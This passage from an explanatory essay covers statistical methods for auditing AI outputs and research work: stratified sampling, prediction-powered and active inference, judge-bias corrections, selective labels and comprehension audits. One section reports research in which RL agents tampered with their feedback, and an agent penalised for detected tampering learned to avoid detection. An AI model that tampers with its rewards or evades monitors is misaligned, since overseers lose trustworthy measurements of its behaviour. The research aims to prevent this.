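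The audit also shows how selective the reviewers were. It will include about 45 hard tasks, and about 21 of them (47%) will be right, compared with 75% of the hard tasks that reviewers chose to label.

If the team had thrown away its old labels and audited 65 of all 1,000 tasks, the margin would have been about 8 points. Keeping the old labels makes the estimate more precise, but only if they are correct. If reviewers guessed on some tasks, the team should also recheck a random sample of the old labels.

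Sampling easy and hard tasks separately helps further. Nearly all the unlabelled easy answers are right, so the team can estimate their accuracy from a few checks. If it checks 11 easy tasks and 54 hard ones, the margin falls to about 2.2 points.

The team should draw the sample after the system finishes its work, so the system can't behave differently on the audited tasks. Random checks can also deter false claims if they are as frequent as the earlier calculation requires.

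### Rare categories

A uniform audit includes few cases from rare categories. If a category makes up 1% of cases, an audit of 500 will include about five of them. Even if all five are free of errors, the team can't rule out an error rate of 45% in that category, because the chance of five clean results at that rate is still 5% (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). With n clean results, the corresponding limit is roughly 3/n, so it takes 300 to bring the limit down to 1%. A uniform audit would need about 30,000 reviews to include that many cases from the category.

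In a stratified audit, the team samples each category separately and weights the results by each category's share of all cases. Suppose a rare category makes up 1% of cases, and the team finds 60 errors in 300 cases from that category and 10 errors in 500 other cases. The raw error rate is 70 out of 800, or 8.8%. The weighted rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 2%, or 2.2%.

This requires a record that identifies each case's category before anyone judges it. The audit must also include cases from every category the team wants to know about. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) gives the example of a model that classifies pictures of clothing. No number of labels for the original pictures was enough to estimate, to the required accuracy, the model's errors on pictures rotated by 20 degrees, so the researchers needed labels for some rotated pictures.

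### Combining a few human labels with many predictions

An AI judge can grade thousands of answers cheaply but makes mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small random sample of human labels to estimate the average mistake and subtract it:

estimate = average prediction − average of (prediction − label) in the human-labelled sample

Suppose a judge approves 92% of 10,000 answers. People check another 400 answers drawn at random from the same source and find 344 (86%) right. The judge approves 368 (92%) of those 400, so its approval rate is 6 points too high, and the estimated accuracy on the 10,000 answers is 92% − 6% = 86%.

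The 400 human labels alone would also give 86%, with a margin of 3.4 points. If the judge disagrees with people on 8% of answers, adding its verdicts cuts the margin to 2.8 points, about what 600 human labels would give. The margin shrinks because the judge's errors vary less from answer to answer than the labels do.

A poor judge makes the estimate less precise, though it stays right on average. If the judge tossed a coin for each answer, the margin would be 6.0 points. *PPI++* (2023) adds a setting that gives inaccurate predictions less weight, or none at all. Even with this setting, predictions may not help when labels are few, according to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026). With 20 human labels and normally distributed data, adding predictions improves the estimate only if their correlation with the labels is above about 0.24.

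The judge also can't train on the labels used to measure its errors, because it will make fewer mistakes on those cases than on others. In an analysis of house prices, Song and colleagues found that reusing the training data made the confidence intervals too narrow. A team with no other labels can split its sample into parts and measure the judge's errors only on parts that the judge didn't train on.

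### Labelling where the predictions are doubtful

A team that can predict well where the judge makes mistakes can label those cases more often. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) give each case its own labelling probability π(x) and use the doubly robust formula from earlier, with the judge's verdicts as its predictions. Because the team sets π itself rather than estimating it, the result is right on average however bad the predictions are. Using the same probability for every case gives the prediction-powered estimate.

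The estimate is most precise when π(x) is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error, measured as the square root of the expected squared error. Suppose the judge is wrong about 2% of 8,000 routine answers and 32% of 2,000 unusual ones, and the team can collect 400 human labels. It should label unusual answers at four times the rate of routine ones, which means labeling 10% of the unusual answers and 2.5% of the routine ones. Zrnic and Candès found in their experiments that active inference could save more than 80% of the labels that standard methods need.

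The team has to guess where the errors are, often from the model's own confidence. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, point out that language models are often overconfident. If the judge is most confident where it makes the most mistakes, the team will label the wrong cases. In the example, the margins of error are:

| How the team spends 400 labels | Confidence is a good guide | Confidence is backwards |
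|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every answer | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Four times the probability where the judge is unsure | 2.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Halfway between the two | 2.4 points | 3.3 points |

Li and colleagues choose the mixture with the smallest estimated error, allowing for mistakes in that estimate. They tested this on survey data about approval of a presidential candidate, with a model trained on too little data. Sampling according to the model's uncertainty did worse than uniform sampling, and their mixture did better than both. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) calculates the best probabilities for other quantities, such as an odds ratio.

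As with weighting, every case should have a nonzero chance of being labelled. Otherwise, the judge's mistakes on answers the team never checks will stay in the estimate.

### When the human labels are a convenience sample

The methods above fail if people chose which cases to label. Suppose the team in the running example has an AI judge that approves every right answer and half of the wrong ones. The judge approves 860 + 70 = 930 of the 1,000 answers, or 93%. If the team measures the judge's mistakes on the 740 tasks that reviewers chose to label, it will find about 20 wrong approvals, or 2.8%. It will subtract this from 93% and report an accuracy of 90.2%. The judge actually overstates accuracy by 7 points, and the team's correction is too small because wrong answers are much more common among the unlabelled tasks.

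Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a different correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of right answers it approves, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects:

accuracy = (share approved + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.93 + 0.5 − 1) / (1 + 0.5 − 1) = 86%, which is correct. The human-labelled cases can differ in accuracy from the rest, as long as the judge is equally likely to approve a wrong answer in both groups.

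But the judge may also make more mistakes on hard tasks. Suppose it approves 25% of wrong answers to easy tasks and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones. It still approves 93% of all answers. Only 5 of the 41 wrong answers that reviewers labelled come from hard tasks, so the judge's estimated specificity is 71%, while its true specificity is 50%. The correction then gives 90.1% instead of 86%. Applying the correction separately to easy and hard tasks would restore the 86%, but the specificity estimate for hard tasks would depend on those five answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) leaves error rates that vary with difficulty to future work.

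The correction can also be imprecise. Lee and colleagues found that on Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the correction more precise than using the same number of human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

Song and colleagues found that when labels were missing not at random, every method they tested was biased, including a plain analysis of the labelled cases. Researchers can't tell from the data whether labelled and unlabelled cases are comparable, so Song and colleagues advise them to justify that assumption using the study's design and outside knowledge. A random audit makes the two groups comparable by choosing which cases to label at random.

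### When a label requires taking a risk

Auditing a skipped answer takes a reviewer's time, but to audit a refused loan, a lender has to make the loan. Suppose the lender earns $200 on each repaid loan and loses $800 on each default, so it breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%. It has always refused a certain kind of applicant and thinks their repayment rate is equally likely to be 90% or 60%. On average, each loan to this group then loses $50, and a trial of 50 loans costs $2,500.

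The trial will almost certainly show which rate is correct. If it is 90%, each later loan earns $100. With 1,000 later applicants, the expected gain is half of $100,000, or $50,000. With only 40 later applicants, it is $2,000, less than the trial costs.

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, worked out when a decision-maker should stop such a trial, for a group of applicants with no recorded differences. If later rewards count for less than immediate ones, the best policy is to accept everyone until the results are bad enough, with more leniency at first, when the lender can still learn something useful, and then stop for good. The lender may therefore stop after a run of bad luck and never discover that the group was creditworthy. If only the long-run average counts, a temporary loss doesn't affect it, so the best policies always accept some applicants.

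Wei also describes a result by Kilbertus and colleagues. If an existing policy always refuses applicants below some score, policies learned from its decisions may never become as good as they could be. Sometimes accepting such applicants at random makes it possible to learn the best policy from the data.

These calculations include only the rewards that someone puts into them. A court that released a random sample of the defendants its judges wanted to detain would get valid labels, but those defendants could commit crimes against other people.

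### Checking actions the system didn't take

Random selection can also remove an incentive to tamper with feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system takes an action and receives feedback on that same action. If the action interferes with the feedback, the system gets a higher score and learns to repeat the action.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the system draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out the first and trains only on a supervisor's rating of the second.

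Suppose a system is equally likely to work or to tamper. The supervisor gives work 1 point and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 points to the next rating. In ordinary training, work scores 1 and tampering scores 10. With decoupled approval, the system tampers half the time whichever action the supervisor is rating, so both ratings rise by 5 on average, to 6 for work and 5 for tampering, which preserves the true difference of 1 point.

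Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples and could move the blocks that stored their feedback:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
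| Feedback the agent could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a tampering detector learned to avoid detection. Much of the reduction in tampering came from using approval itself, since agents trained on approval had no reason to set up future chances to tamper. Decoupling reduced tampering further, to the level of an agent whose feedback was secure. The table shows the versions based on policy gradients. A version based on another algorithm still tampered in 12% of episodes.

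Decoupled approval assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all actions equally. This assumption fails when an action improves only its own rating, such as writing a wrong answer that persuades the reviewer. The method also assumes that the supervisor's ratings are accurate. In the experiment, they came from a network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge an action without seeing its results, which can be harder than judging one that the system took. So the method protects labels from some kinds of interference but can't provide a label when the supervisor is unable to give one.

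### When the auditor can't judge the case

Random selection ensures that hard cases enter an audit, but the auditor may be no better at judging them than the original reviewers. Suppose the auditors in the running example settle only 45 of their 65 tasks, and 35 of those are right. The team will estimate an accuracy of 90.1% if it drops the other 20 tasks, or about 88% if the auditors toss a coin for each of them.

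The team should instead let auditors answer "can't tell" and report the result as a range. Each unsettled task in the audit represents four tasks, so 80 of the 1,000 tasks remain unknown. Apart from sampling error, accuracy is between 83.9% and 91.9%. The audit narrowed the original 26-point range to 8 points, and more random sampling with the same auditors wouldn't narrow it further.

The simplest remedy is to give those 20 tasks to better-qualified people with more time. If the team can have only ten labeled, it should choose them at random and count each as eight tasks. This supplies the missing labels when the tasks were too long or the material was unfamiliar. It can also settle some disagreements between experts, such as those that *TASTE* traced to misreadings. If experts still disagree after careful work, their verdict is a noisier label. If they all share a mistaken belief, additional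 experts who hold it will repeat the mistake.

### Ruling out wrong answers

A specialist who can't find the right answer may still know that some answers are wrong. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgements, called *complementary labels*, to measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

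Suppose each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. The team picks one answer at random and asks the relevant specialist whether it is correct. A "yes" is an ordinary label, and a "no" rules out one answer. A system that is right never chooses the answer that was ruled out. A system that is wrong chooses it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong answers. If q is the share of ruled-out answers that the system avoided, its accuracy is

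(K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four possible answers and q = 90%, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

These labels contain less information than ordinary ones, so a team measuring a system with accuracy A needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) of them to match the precision of n ordinary labels. That is about 3.9 times as many with four possible answers and an accuracy of 70%, and 71 times as many with 16 possible answers and an accuracy of 20%. Converting q to accuracy also magnifies specialists' mistakes. If those mistakes shift q by 1 point, the estimated accuracy shifts by 3 points with four possible answers and by 15 points with 16.

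Yin and colleagues got more stable results by combining complementary labels with the ordinary labels they had. They also used complementary labels to choose between designs for AI agents on three benchmarks, and the resulting agents did better than standard hand-designed ones. But they created the specialists' judgements from the benchmarks' answer keys, so real specialists might do worse.

Complementary labels are noisier but still measure the right thing, as long as the specialists are reliable and the question has a fixed list of answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be put in this form. In debugging, for instance, engineers could each say whether a fault comes from their own part of a product. Listing the possible answers is harder when the task is to judge a research proposal.

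### Help from AI and proof checkers

An AI assistant could look for errors and let a person decide whether they are real. This may settle cases that the person couldn't have judged alone, but the assistant can miss errors. AI reviewers, for example, missed most of the concerns that people raised about agent instruction files. The person's verdict is therefore a noisier label, and the noise is hard to measure in the cases where people most need help.

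Suppose assisted reviewers approve 60% of a set of hard answers. On cases with known answers, they approve 90% of right answers and reject 70% of wrong ones, so the Rogan–Gladen correction gives an estimated accuracy of 50%. If they still approve 90% of right answers on the hard set but reject only 50% of wrong ones, the true accuracy is 25%. A team can test assisted reviewers by planting known errors in hard answers, but the system's own errors may be harder to spot than the planted ones.

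For some mathematics and software, a machine-checkable formal proof supplies the missing label. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, because otherwise the label applies to a different question. A failed attempt to write a formal proof doesn't show that the informal argument is wrong, so counting such cases as errors would understate accuracy. A proof checker also can't determine whether an experiment measures what its designers intended.

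### Waiting for later outcomes

Some missing labels become available later. A failed replication can supply the label for a research claim, and a bug report shows that a code change was faulty. But the lack of a bug report may mean only that nobody has found the fault yet.

Suppose 10% of changes contain a serious bug, and users find half of the remaining bugs every six months. After three months, users will have found 29% of the bugs. A team that counts all changes without a reported bug as sound will record a bug rate of 2.9%. Thoroughly testing a random sample of changes would give a better estimate than waiting for reports.

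Bodkin and colleagues discuss a proposal by Chan and colleagues for AI developers to examine past defects and record how much human and automated review the defective work had received. This could show which kinds of review miss defects. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the information arrives late, perhaps after the company has used the defective work to train another model.

### Auditing what people understand

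Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for AI research understand it. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it before telling the people responsible that it had been chosen. Those people would then explain the work at a meeting called at short notice, without using AI to produce their answers. They would not have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field understands.

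Auditors would grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the problem was fixed. If the meeting didn't take place in time, the work would go on hold until it did. With this explicit default, people would gain nothing by avoiding the audit.

Auditors could choose work because it is important or new, or because of warning signs such as little human review. Bodkin and colleagues want them to choose some of it at random or by stratified sampling across departments, so that they can track trends. Auditors could cancel other audits after preparing for them if the risk seemed low, but they would have to complete the random ones. Otherwise, the random sample would also lack results for work that seemed low-risk.

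If a share f of the work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance takes 17 audits when f = 25% and 90 when f = 5%. This assumes that failures are independent. If they cluster in a few teams, auditing the same team repeatedly is less informative.

Finding a failure takes fewer audits than measuring how common failures are. If 4 of 17 random audits find failures, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate still runs from about 7% to 50%. Auditors can find a failure sooner by using warning signs to choose what to audit. Suppose 5% of all work fails, but 20% of work with warning signs does. A 99% chance of finding at least one failure then takes 21 audits of work with warning signs, compared with 90 random audits. But the failure rate in the targeted audits would be four times the overall rate, which is why Bodkin and colleagues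 want random and targeted audits reported separately.

A comprehension audit labels whether a team understands its work, rather than whether the work is correct. A team may understand its work well and still be wrong, or be unable to explain work that happens to be correct. The audits could improve other labels indirectly, since people who expect to explain their work may check it more carefully. Nobody has tried them, and the proposed grading rules still need testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand the work.
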